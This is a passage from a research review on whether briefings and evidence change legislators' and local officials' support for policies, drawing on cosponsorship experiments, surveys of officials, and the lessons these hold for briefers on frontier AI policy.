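The extra signatures came mostly from members who already tended to agree with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by the share of the sponsor's other bills that each member had cosponsored. Where that share was low, briefings made almost no difference. At the average share, 17 per cent, members signed 10.7 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 5.1 per cent of the rest, and the gap widened as the share rose. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect, because it is statistically significant when Zelizer measures agreement during the same session but not when he uses the previous session. The previous session is the safer measure because the briefings can't have influenced it.

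His explanation is that uncertainty about a bill puts legislators off signing it. In his model, a bill is worth this much to a legislator:

−(m − x)² − v

Here x is the legislator's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 1, m is where they expect the bill to fall on that scale, and v is the variance of their guess, which measures how unsure they are. They become likely to sign when the value passes a cut-off, say −0.05.

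Suppose two legislators know nothing about a bill, so every position seems equally likely to them. Then m is 0.5 and v is about 0.083. The bill is worth −0.093 to a legislator whose ideal is 0.6 and −0.243 to one whose ideal is 0.9, so neither is likely to sign. If a briefing confirms that the bill falls at about 0.5 and cuts v to 0.01, these values rise to −0.02 and −0.17, but only the first is above the cut-off.

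Zelizer calls the result polarisation because the briefings won over sympathetic members but didn't change the positions of the others. This is milder than the polarisation in the nanotechnology experiment, where the same text pushed people with different values in opposite directions. Still, a briefing campaign could add cosponsors to a bill while widening the gap between sympathetic members and the rest.

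There is no sign that the briefings worked only by reminding members that a bill existed. Zelizer argues that members must notice a bill once it comes up for a vote, so a reminder should have mattered only for bills that never reached the floor. The effect was 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 for those that didn't, though splitting the data makes both estimates quite imprecise.

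### The badly drafted bill

Information can also lower support. One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to turn powerful lobbyists against it, and the briefings were critical of it. Among members not briefed on this bill, 78 per cent cosponsored it and 93 per cent voted for it. Briefed members were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. In the model, a briefing like this moves m away from what the legislator wants, which can outweigh the gain from being more certain.

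Judging by the percentages, only 21 members got this briefing, so the interval for its effect on votes is wide, from 34 points lower to 1 point higher. Zelizer concedes that he singled out the bill after the fact, but he finds it reassuring that legislators withheld support from flawed legislation. It is less reassuring given that the sponsor corrected the error between the briefings and the vote, so the briefed members were withholding support from a bill that no longer had the flaw. A warning about AI could likewise keep influencing policymakers after it was no longer accurate, for instance if a developer fixed the weakness that a demonstration had exposed.

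This bill attracted 56 of the experiment's 115 signatures, which obscures some of the briefings' effect on the other 15 bills. On those, the figures imply that members signed in 28 of 283 briefed pairs (9.9 per cent) and 31 of 857 unbriefed pairs (3.6 per cent). Excluding an inconvenient case after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a treatment's effect, so this difference is only a hint that favourable briefings worked better than the headline figure suggests.

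### How support spread between officemates

In 2016, Zelizer ran another experiment, with 81 members and 16 new veterans' bills, to measure whether briefing one member also affected that member's officemates. Most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues, always from their own party and often friends, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer randomized the briefings so that no two officemates got one on the same bill, which let him estimate the effect of an officemate's briefing separately from the effect of a member's own.

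Zelizer combined both years in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) and reported that support spread between officemates. His dissertation gives an effect of 4.5 points for a member's own briefing and 3.5 points for an officemate's, so the spillover was 79 per cent as large as the direct effect. In the 2022 interview he put it at about 60 per cent. The difference matters little because both effects are so uncertain. The interval runs from about 1 to 8 points for the direct effect and from about 0.4 to 6.6 for the spillover, so the true ratio could be close to zero or well above one.

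The spillover finding also depends entirely on the second year. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) show a spillover of 0.0 points in 2015 and 6.4 in 2016. The direct effect looks steadier, at 4.3 points in 2015 and 4.4 in 2016. But the interval for the 2016 estimate runs from about −3 to 12 points, so that estimate alone would not show that briefings work.

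The timing of the signatures fits the idea that members copy each other. Zelizer handed out the reports between weeks five and eight of a 14-week session. According to *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), briefed members began to sign more bills around week eight or nine, and their officemates only around week ten or twelve. Spillover was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor but 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Members apparently looked to a colleague when they would soon have to vote. If so, researchers who count supporters soon after a round of AI briefings will miss some of the effect.

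Political scientists call this cue-taking, in which a legislator who can't study every bill follows someone who has. Earlier experiments found less evidence for it. Zelizer notes that Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used the lottery that assigns offices in Congress and found no sizeable influence between neighbours, and that Alexander Coppock found none between legislators with similar ideologies in another state. But the lottery may have put members next to colleagues whose advice they didn't want, whereas the officemates in Zelizer's study had mostly chosen each other.

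Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, instead studied colleagues who already worked together. He looked at members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing, and found that the people who usually cosponsored their bills began to vote with them more on that committee's subjects. The increase was 3.9 votes per session, he told the Niskanen Center. That is small compared with the hundreds of votes in a session, but these members already agreed 73 per cent of the time, which left limited disagreement to remove. Party leaders chose who joined each committee, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a lottery would provide. It does suggest that a briefer should pay attention to whom a legislator's colleagues regard as the expert.

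### Discussion across party lines

Officemates from the same party can spread support only within that party. In another experiment, Zelizer tested whether discussion could spread it between parties. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators each offered at least two of their own bills, and he randomly chose one for each to present at a meeting. In the first year, nine members came to present. Among audience members from the other party, 38 per cent cosponsored the chosen bills, compared with 10 per cent for the bills not chosen.

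That gap shrank when he repeated the experiment. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalysed the data from both years and reproduced his published results. In the repeat, the gap was 6.6 points for members of the other party who attended, or 5.9 after adjustment. Across all legislators, including the many who stayed away, the effect was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Bills that the caucus discussed were no more likely to pass.

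Another bill quickly lost such support. A first-term Democrat told the caucus about a plan to require booster seats for children up to age 12. The discussion was friendly, and nobody mentioned the political danger. A Republican member signed on, and the bill passed the House with most Republicans in favour. While it awaited the governor's signature, Tea Party activists attacked it as government meddling in parenting, and conservative radio joined the attack. Legislators recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the House now opposed. The Republican cosponsor withdrew, and Republicans then punished the sponsor by removing their names from his other bills.

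### The same facts from a lobbyist

In the 2016 experiment, some members were randomly assigned to a second messenger, a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran, knew the legislature well and campaigned on veterans' issues. He gave the same information as Zelizer, also face to face, and reported meeting 22 of his 24 members, but his briefings had no detectable effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) combined this result with three experiments in a Northern state, where professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on higher-education programmes and asked them to tweet their support.

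| Experiment | How the lobbyist gave the information | Sign of support | Control group | Lobbied group | Estimated effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | In person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| North, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| North, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| North, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 (no useful interval) |

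The three Northern experiments provide little evidence about in-person briefings. Hardly anyone tweeted. The 2016 percentages represent six tweets in one group and three in the other, and nobody in either group tweeted in 2018. In 2016 and 2017 the control group also got an email asking for a tweet, so those experiments tested only the effect of adding research to the request. Legislators who got the research in both years tweeted no more than those who never got it.

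The Southern experiment makes the fairer comparison because only the messenger differed. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust a nonpartisan staffer more. They note that theoretical predictions differ. In one standard model, lobbyists have little effect if legislators consider the lobbyists' goals extreme, but in other models lobbyists can have more effect if legislators can check the facts or expect to deal with them again.

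The evidence that the messenger mattered is weak. Members signed 26.7 per cent of the bills Zelizer covered, a far better result than the advocate's, but chance had given him more than his share of two popular bills. Adjusting for this cut his estimated effect to 4.0 points, with an interval from about −2 to 10. The gap between the two messengers is 5.2 points, with a rough interval from −2 to 12, so they may have been equally persuasive. An estimate in the supplementary materials also suggests that the data are noisy. It puts the advocate's effect at 0.7 points on the members he briefed and 4.4 points on their officemates, and it is hard to see how he could have persuaded mainly people he never met.

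Zelizer's 2015 result makes it more plausible that a trusted staffer can persuade members, but it can't show that a lobbyist would have failed that year, because no lobbyist took part. A larger experiment with both staffers and lobbyists would settle the question better than more debate about this one.

Lobbyists may also influence legislators in ways that these experiments couldn't detect. All four began after someone had drafted the bill or budget item, and Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence before then, when they can shape the text or win over a committee chair. Where lobbyists make their case may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and co-authors in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking a staff member to dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol.

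A group's name may also influence legislators more than its research does, since a legislator can learn something from a familiar group's endorsement without trusting its statistics. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, studied the letters in which members of Congress ask colleagues to support a bill. Bills endorsed by well-connected interest groups gained more cosponsors, especially early on and among members who knew little about the subject. This evidence is observational, and groups may endorse bills that would have done well anyway.

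Information about voters seems to influence legislators more than information about policy. Zelizer cites a field experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson in which some legislators became up to 50 points more likely to vote against a tax cut after learning that their constituents opposed it. In another, by Daniel Bergan, emails from a grassroots campaign raised votes for a smoke-free workplace bill by 8 to 14 points. Showing legislators a local opinion poll on AI is therefore a different treatment from showing them a technical report, and researchers should test the two separately.

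### Mayors in Brazil and offices in Congress

Cosponsoring a bill is a small commitment for a legislator, and most of the bills in Zelizer's first experiment never reached a vote. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that information changed what governments did, in experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers first offered mayors the results of evaluations of public programmes. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones, which suggests they were paying attention to the quality of the evidence.

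For the second experiment, Hjort and Moreira's team invited mayors to a session at a national convention about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Officials left with a printed brief. The information made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. Columbia Business School describes the gain among those who attended as 33 per cent, measured 15 to 24 months later. Together, the two figures imply that the share of municipalities sending letters rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

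This effect is larger and longer-lasting than Zelizer's, and it was measured on a more concrete outcome. But reminder letters are among the easiest policies to adopt, because they raise revenue, hardly anyone lobbies against them, and a mayor can start sending them without asking a parliament. In the earlier support model, the session raised the mayors' efficacy belief for a measure whose cost was already close to zero. Compute reporting has a higher cost, and no single legislator can adopt it.

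Max Crowley and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the US Congress of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects congressional offices with researchers who can answer their questions about children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024) reports that ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and policy analysis. It also reports that the later trial found an effect on how much members used research in legislation. This outcome is not the same as support for a particular measure, because members can cite research in a bill that expands a programme or in one that cuts it. The same limitation applies to the randomised trial in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), which studied state legislators' use of research in public discourse. For AI briefers, the pilot's most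 useful lesson may be that offices asked for help when someone offered to answer their own questions.

### From veterans' bills to frontier AI

Zelizer chose veterans' bills partly because he didn't want an experiment to sway a contested law. Only one of the 16 bills in 2015 drew any votes against it, and the bills that failed did so mostly because of their cost to the state. Avoiding contested laws is a sensible ethical rule, but it means there are few experiments on them, where campaigners most want results. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a famous issue such as Obamacare.

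The members also had few other sources of information on veterans' issues. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented a veterans' group, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. After that, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. A short briefing could supply much of the information members lacked. A legislator working on AI hears from developers, campaigners and agencies, who often give opposite advice, so one more meeting should usually add less.

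Another difference is that Zelizer explained what a bill would do and what it would cost, while many AI briefings explain a danger. A legislator who learns that AI could help someone build a biological weapon may be just as unsure as before, or more unsure, about what a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve. In Zelizer's model, more uncertainty about a bill lowers support for it. A page on the bill's threshold, the companies it covers and the cost of complying would be closer to what he tested, as would a neutral messenger, such as an analyst from the Congressional Research Service.

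Even where his result holds, it implies modest gains. If a campaign briefed 100 members on one AI bill and matched the 2015 effect, it would win about five extra cosponsors, with a confidence interval from one to ten. Most would probably be members who already leaned that way. A US bill on compute reporting could therefore gain more Democrats but few Republicans, and look more partisan than before. Spillover might add a few cosponsors later, and supporters of AI rules in the British Parliament may have recruited colleagues in a similar way, but there too it would tend to spread between friends. The booster-seat bill is a reason not to count cosponsors as votes before organised opponents have responded.

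A researcher could adapt Zelizer's design to AI by using the many AI bills now before Congress and briefing each member on some bills but not others. In the closest randomised test on AI so far, researchers emailed state legislators and measured their attention, not their votes. Zelizer's method assumes that a briefing on one bill doesn't change a member's view of the next. He checked this for his 32 veterans' bills and found no clear sign of a problem. The assumption would almost certainly fail for AI, because a member alarmed by a briefing on a licensing bill would still be alarmed when considering a reporting bill. A researcher could avoid this by giving every member the same briefing on the risks and randomising only the pages on particular bills. The experiment would then show how information about a bill affects legislators who already know the risks, but measuring the effect of the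 risk briefing itself would require a separate control group.

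## Survey experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Researchers can use questionnaires to test how officials respond to evidence on a divisive subject without the risk of influencing a contested law. The results seem to conflict. Danish councillors often misread figures that contradicted their political views, while American officials mostly shifted their views towards whatever evidence they read.

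### One table, two readings

In November 2014, Baekgaard et al., in *Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 of them (39 per cent) responded. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and care for the elderly, and the parties have long argued over how much of this work to give to private companies. Three questions placed each councillor on a scale from 0, for the strongest supporters of private provision, to 1, for the strongest supporters of public provision. Later in the survey, some of them saw invented figures on how parents rated two schools:

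| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Councillors had to say which school performed better. The correct answer was the private school, where 84 per cent of parents were satisfied, compared with 77 per cent at the public school. As in the gun-control example, comparing only the biggest numbers gives the wrong answer. Others saw the same figures with the labels switched, so that the public school did better, or with the neutral names School A and School B.

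When the suppliers had neutral names, 73 to 77 per cent of councillors got the answer right, whatever their politics. The labels changed that. The published regression gives the log-odds of a right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the table above, with *a* as the councillor's place on the scale, the coefficients add up to:

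log-odds = 3.72 − 3.47 × a

For the strongest supporter of private provision, *a* is 0 and the log-odds are 3.72. That means odds of about 41 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance of a right answer. For the strongest supporter of public provision, the log-odds are 0.25, the odds about 1.3 to 1 and the chance 56 per cent. The same calculation for the switched labels completes the comparison:

| Councillor | Right when the private school did better | Right when the public school did better |
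|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporter of private provision | 98% | 42% |
| Strongest supporter of public provision | 56% | 92% |

About 98% of councillors at one end of the scale and 56% at the other would conclude from the first table that the private school did better. These percentages are rough because they come from a curve fitted to about 120 readers of each version.

Other councillors read similar figures on road maintenance, which Danish parties argue about less than schools, and still showed bias. When the private contractor did better, the gap between the two ends of the scale was 51 points, the largest in either experiment. When the public supplier did better, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. A representative sample of 1,006 Danish citizens answered the same questions, and their bias did not differ significantly from that of the politicians.

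Some councillors may have had good reasons for their answers. Someone who has visited many public schools might doubt that one small table outweighs that experience. But Baekgaard et al. think motivated reasoning is the more likely explanation, because they told councillors to judge from the figures.

### More evidence, and a demand for reasons

Baekgaard et al. tested whether more evidence persuades councillors who disagree with its conclusion. The councillors saw figures on how many patients recovered after rehabilitation at a public and a private provider. Each councillor was given one, three or five rows of figures, with each row covering a different injury. In every row, about 83 per cent of patients recovered with one provider and 75 per cent with the other.

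Where the private provider did better, going from one row of evidence to five widened the gap between councillors at the two ends of the scale from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the answer, whose share of right answers rose from 77 to 92 per cent. Among those who disliked it, the share fell from about 50 to 42 per cent in the regression estimates, which could easily be chance. The gap also widened where the public provider did better, but not significantly, so it is unclear whether extra evidence makes opponents worse at reading it. It didn't help them here, but each new row only repeated the pattern of the last, and a different kind of evidence might have done better.

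Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, were more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argued that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years.

Another remedy is to make people justify their judgements, which psychologists have found often leads ordinary people to reason more carefully. Public administration researchers Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested this on 889 Danish councillors, using a similar table about care for the elderly. They warned some councillors to expect to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better.

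The warning increased councillors' bias. Without it, they had a 57 per cent chance of answering correctly when the figures were least welcome and a 92 per cent chance when they were most welcome. With it, the chances were 44 and 98 per cent. The same warning seemed to reduce bias among members of the public, though the evidence for this was weaker.

In a separate experiment two years later, councillors who had to give reasons spent an average of 29 seconds reading the information, compared with 24 seconds for the rest, so they were not being lazy. They may have used the extra time to prepare a defence. The warning that they would have to give reasons strengthened the bias only among councillors with at least five years in office, and had no effect on those elected the year before. When the figures were unwelcome, the experienced councillors more often based their arguments on other considerations,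 such as fairness or staff training. Christensen and Moynihan compared experienced and new councillors after seeing the results, so the comparison needs repeating. Their survey went to the same 2,445 people in the same months as the one on schools, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Accountability can also make politicians more accurate. In a field experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, some US state legislators received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and lose them votes. Fact-checkers later gave these legislators fewer negative ratings than others. However, politicians who have to defend a position in public may worry more about seeming inconsistent than about being wrong.

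### American officials who changed their minds

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, found officials much more willing to update their views. In a national survey, US state and local policymakers read established expert findings on three policy debates, which included rent control and genetically engineered crops, judging by the research Lee cites. Republicans were more likely to welcome some of the findings and Democrats others. Lee compared officials who had read the evidence with officials who hadn't, and compared the same officials' answers before and after reading it. In both comparisons, officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

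Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis with Lee's code in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results, apart from minor inconsistencies. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't show that other officials would respond the same way.

A newer experiment did use another group. In *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Good Authority, 2025), Daniel Bergan, who ran the smoke-free workplace experiment, and three colleagues describe a survey of 232 elected local officials in the US. Each official read real evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour stand-your-ground laws, which widen the right to self-defence, and focused deterrence, a crime-reduction strategy. Liberals tend to favour rent control and cash assistance. The evidence was randomly chosen to be either strong, from several large studies,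 or weak, from one small study or an anecdote. For cash assistance, the strong version reported reviews of American programmes which found that recipients did not work less, while the weak version was a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Conservative officials found strong evidence for cash assistance less convincing than liberal officials did, but both groups found strong evidence on rent control about equally convincing. This suggests that officials' opinions of the evidence poorly predict whether it will change their positions.

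### Why the results differ

Party conflict doesn't fully explain why the Danish politicians resisted the evidence and the Americans updated their views, because rent control and stand-your-ground laws divide American politicians at least as much as road maintenance divides Danish ones. The setting may still matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a study of citizens, found that partisans updated less when the context was hostile. Neither American survey reproduced a live dispute in which party leaders attack the evidence and anyone who accepts it.

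The clarity of the evidence is a better explanation. Each Danish table had one right answer, but councillors had to compare proportions to find it, and the wrong school or supplier had the larger numbers. A councillor who favoured the public school could look at the raw numbers, 107 and 47, and go no further. The American officials read conclusions stated in words, which were harder to misread in favour of their own views. This is a guess, since nobody has shown both kinds of evidence to the same officials. Adding percentages to half of the Danish tables would be an easy way to test it.

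The studies also measured different things. The Danish questions had a right answer, while the American surveys also asked about support for policies. Resistance appeared on the factual questions and movement on the policy ones, which may be surprising, because officials can admit that a private school did well without committing to privatisation. However, the Danish researchers were looking for a gap between two camps, while the Americans were looking for movement. If support for a bill rises from 5 to 6 among Democrats and from 2 to 3 among Republicans, both parties have updated but the gap between them is unchanged.

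In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked American officials and members of the public the same factual questions. The officials' answers were consistently more accurate, but the gap between the parties was just as wide among officials as among the public.

A politician can also accept evidence but change which goals they prioritize. In an earlier experiment by Christensen and others, left-leaning Danish politicians generally considered exam results less important than pupils' well-being. They reversed that order when the evidence showed that public schools got better exam results than private ones. A legislator could likewise accept everything in a briefing on AI-assisted hacking and then decide that economic growth matters more. A researcher who tested only the legislator's knowledge of hacking would count the briefing as a success.

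The effect of evidence on support also depends on how closely the evidence bears on the measure. Bergan and his colleagues, like Zelizer, gave officials evidence about the policies themselves, so a change of belief could lead directly to a change in support. A briefing that covers only the danger of frontier AI gives no evidence about the governance measures, so any effect on support for them would be less direct.

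### Misjudging uncertainty and scale

Officials can misjudge evidence even when no party has a stake in it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or aid-agency staff. Participants estimated how likely a cash programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies and then answered again.

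The benchmark for a rational response was a version of Bayes' rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + study variance)

Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, the weight on the study, k, is 0.5 and the new estimate is 3. If the study is much less precise, with a variance of 4, k is 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 2.4. An official who ignores precision would raise the estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

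Participants made the error of adjusting their expectations more after better-than-expected results than after worse ones, and they also gave too little weight to the results' precision. The evidence for the second error is weaker, as it was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. In a simulation of both errors over six new studies, the typical participant ended up expecting a rise of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under the formula, and was too confident in that estimate. Government officials started with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes.

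Vivalt and Coville also spent a small amount of real money according to the choices of one participant, drawn at random. When the cash programme's results were one percentage point better, participants gave it 7.1 percentage points more of the budget. When its results were less precise, they gave it 8.4 points less and put 5.7 points more into further research. So they did notice uncertainty, even if they underrated it. The same desire for more information might increase support for compute reporting, which is partly a way for governments to find out more.

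Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether officials respond to the size of a benefit. They invited 1,469 US federal employees whose work involves evidence about programmes, and 191 completed the survey. Each read about six hypothetical programmes, such as one providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. The descriptions gave randomly varied figures for the number of people reached, the effect on them and how long it lasted. The officials then chose the highest price at which they would fund each programme, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

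Officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, based on a measured elasticity of 0.33 (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). They responded more to how long the benefits lasted than to how many people received them. The American public was even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

Two simple aids made officials more sensitive to impact. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so that officials valued ten times the impact nearly four times as much. A calculator that converted each price into a yearly cost for each person helped raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that they valued ten times the impact about 3.4 times as much. The calculator added no new facts, so officials must have found the original figures hard to use. Some of the remaining insensitivity may be reasonable, because officials can value a programme for reasons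 other than its measured impact.

Officials who were more certain of their answers also responded more to impact. Toma and Bell report a strong link between sensitivity to impact and experience of similar decisions, but the World Bank's summary of their work, *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, reports no link with experience of evaluation.

Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research. Officials with similar preferences might be persuaded more by a report of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital in their own state than by a carefully controlled test elsewhere.

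### What a questionnaire can't capture

Most officials invited to these surveys didn't respond. The response rate was 39 per cent in the Danish school study, 13 per cent in Toma and Bell's, and 31 per cent at Vivalt and Coville's main workshops. Bergan and his colleagues drew on a database of more than 15,000 local officials. If all of them received the email, fewer than 2 per cent took part.

Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the officials who respond, but it provides no information about the others, who may care less about evidence. If strong evidence moved the 13 per cent who respond by one point and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across all officials would be 0.13 points, and the survey's estimate would be nearly eight times as large.

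Most of the choices were also hypothetical, and officials didn't have to defend them to a party leader or a donor. It is hard to tell how many votes a one-point rise in support would change, since an official who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still opposes the policy. Officials may also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially if they answer the same question before and after reading the evidence. Because they usually answer within minutes of reading it, the surveys can't show whether the effect would last through a week of lobbying by opponents. In these respects, Zelizer's records of cosponsorship are better evidence, even though they concern less divisive bills.

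Low stakes can also exaggerate resistance to evidence. People sometimes answer factual survey questions in a way that shows support for their side. A councillor who misreads an invented table loses nothing, but might calculate more carefully before signing a real contract. Also, most of the elected politicians in these experiments were local, and national legislators face more pressure from their parties.

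### Evidence about frontier AI

Some evidence about frontier AI, like the Danish tables, has one correct reading. If one model completes 47 of 56 simulated attacks and another completes 107 of 139, the first succeeds more often (84% against 77%). A briefer should give the percentages and state the conclusion, so that policymakers don't have to work it out.

Forecasts of AI risk leave more room for motivated reasoning than a table of school ratings does, because nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI, and experts disagree about it. Suppose one expert tells a legislator that the chance of disaster is 15 per cent and another says 1 per cent. In the earlier model of support, compute reporting is worth 7.5 by the first forecast and 0.5 by the second, against a cost of 5, so the legislator can cite a qualified expert to justify either vote. Motivated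 reasoning is also harder to detect in this case, because a researcher can't mark either vote as wrong.

The officials in Lee's study read established findings, so his results apply best to the narrower claims on which AI experts agree, such as what a model did in a particular test. The results are a weaker guide to how policymakers would respond to a disputed probability. If officials pay too little attention to precision, giving them the average of many forecasts without the spread may leave them far too confident.

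Toma and Bell's results suggest that describing a larger catastrophe may not help much. If legislators are as insensitive to scale as those federal employees, a disaster with ten times as many deaths would seem only about twice as important to prevent. Showing legislators compute reporting, audits and licensing side by side might help them more. An impact calculator would be harder to build honestly, because it would need an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, and for AI any such estimate would be largely guesswork.

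The Danish experiments also give briefers a reason to speak to legislators before they take a public position, though nobody has tested this on AI policy. A legislator with no stated view on compute reporting has nothing to defend, but an experienced one who has to justify earlier opposition at a hearing may become more fixed in it.

In *What policymakers want* (2026), policymakers compare two programmes and say which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use. The researchers vary each programme's cost, the number of people studied and the type of evidence, from a focus group to a randomised experiment. A study of AI governance could use the same design to compare pairs of rules, varying whether the evidence came from a test or a forecast and whether experts agreed. This would show how much support a rule loses when experts disagree about the danger.

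## What officials think about AI and what gets their attention

The officials in those experiments had agreed to read whatever the researchers showed them. In real life, a campaigner first has to get a busy legislator to look at the material. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested what makes legislators look at it.

### An email to every state legislator

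In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 of them. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails either told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other AI's social and ethical effects. The story about competition described the growing rivalry between the US and China, and the one about social and ethical effects described how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error.

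Every email also invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices engaged with the control email. That share was probably small, because most legislators ignore such messages. When the same researchers invited legislators to a survey soon afterwards, about 2 per cent took part. If 5 per cent of the control offices engaged, expert information would raise the share to 6.4 per cent and stories to 6.7 per cent, which is one or two more offices per 100 emails.

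Stories did no worse than expert information, which surprised the researchers because governments put so much effort into getting technical advice on AI. But the experiment can't show that the two were exactly equal. If each kind of email went to about 2,430 offices and the invented base rate were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for stories' advantage would run from about −1.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

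The competition and ethics versions of the email also did equally well, among both Democrats and Republicans. This is evidence against the idea that briefers must talk about China to get attention, at least in state legislatures in 2021. It is little evidence of how framing affects support, because an office might click on an email about wrongful arrests to prepare a case against regulation.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more to both stories and expert information, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information most but are the hardest to reach. The stronger response in states new to AI fits Zelizer's experience with veterans' bills, on which members had few other sources. It also suggests that the same emails would have less effect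 today, when hardly any legislator is new to the subject.

A click is only the first step between a briefing and a rule, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. Nobody asked the offices whether they supported any measure. The experiment also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, and its stories differed from most frontier-risk briefings. The arrest of Robert Williams was a real event. A briefer can tell similar stories about AI-assisted hacking, but a story about people losing control of AI has to be partly imaginary, and legislators may find it less interesting or less credible.

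Legislators can now also consult AI, a source of information that hardly existed in 2021. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27 per cent said that AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. AI is now level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). An aide checking a briefer's claims about compute reporting may therefore ask a chatbot made by one of the companies that would have to report.

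### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on how officials' views of AI have changed comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in November 2022.

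| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Chance can't explain the 18-point rise in support for regulation, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 24 points. Republicans seem to have moved further than Democrats. Hatz and colleagues also fitted a regression to the answers, which they scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), allowing for age, education and other differences. It gives this estimate of the change from 2022 to 2023:

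change = 0.374 + 0.142 × party

The analysis codes party as 0 for Democrats, 1 for independents and 2 for Republicans. Democrats moved by about 0.37 points and Republicans by about 0.66, which shrank the estimated gap between them from 0.73 to 0.44. The extra Republican movement is uncertain, because the estimate of 0.142 points per step on the party scale has an interval from about zero to 0.284.

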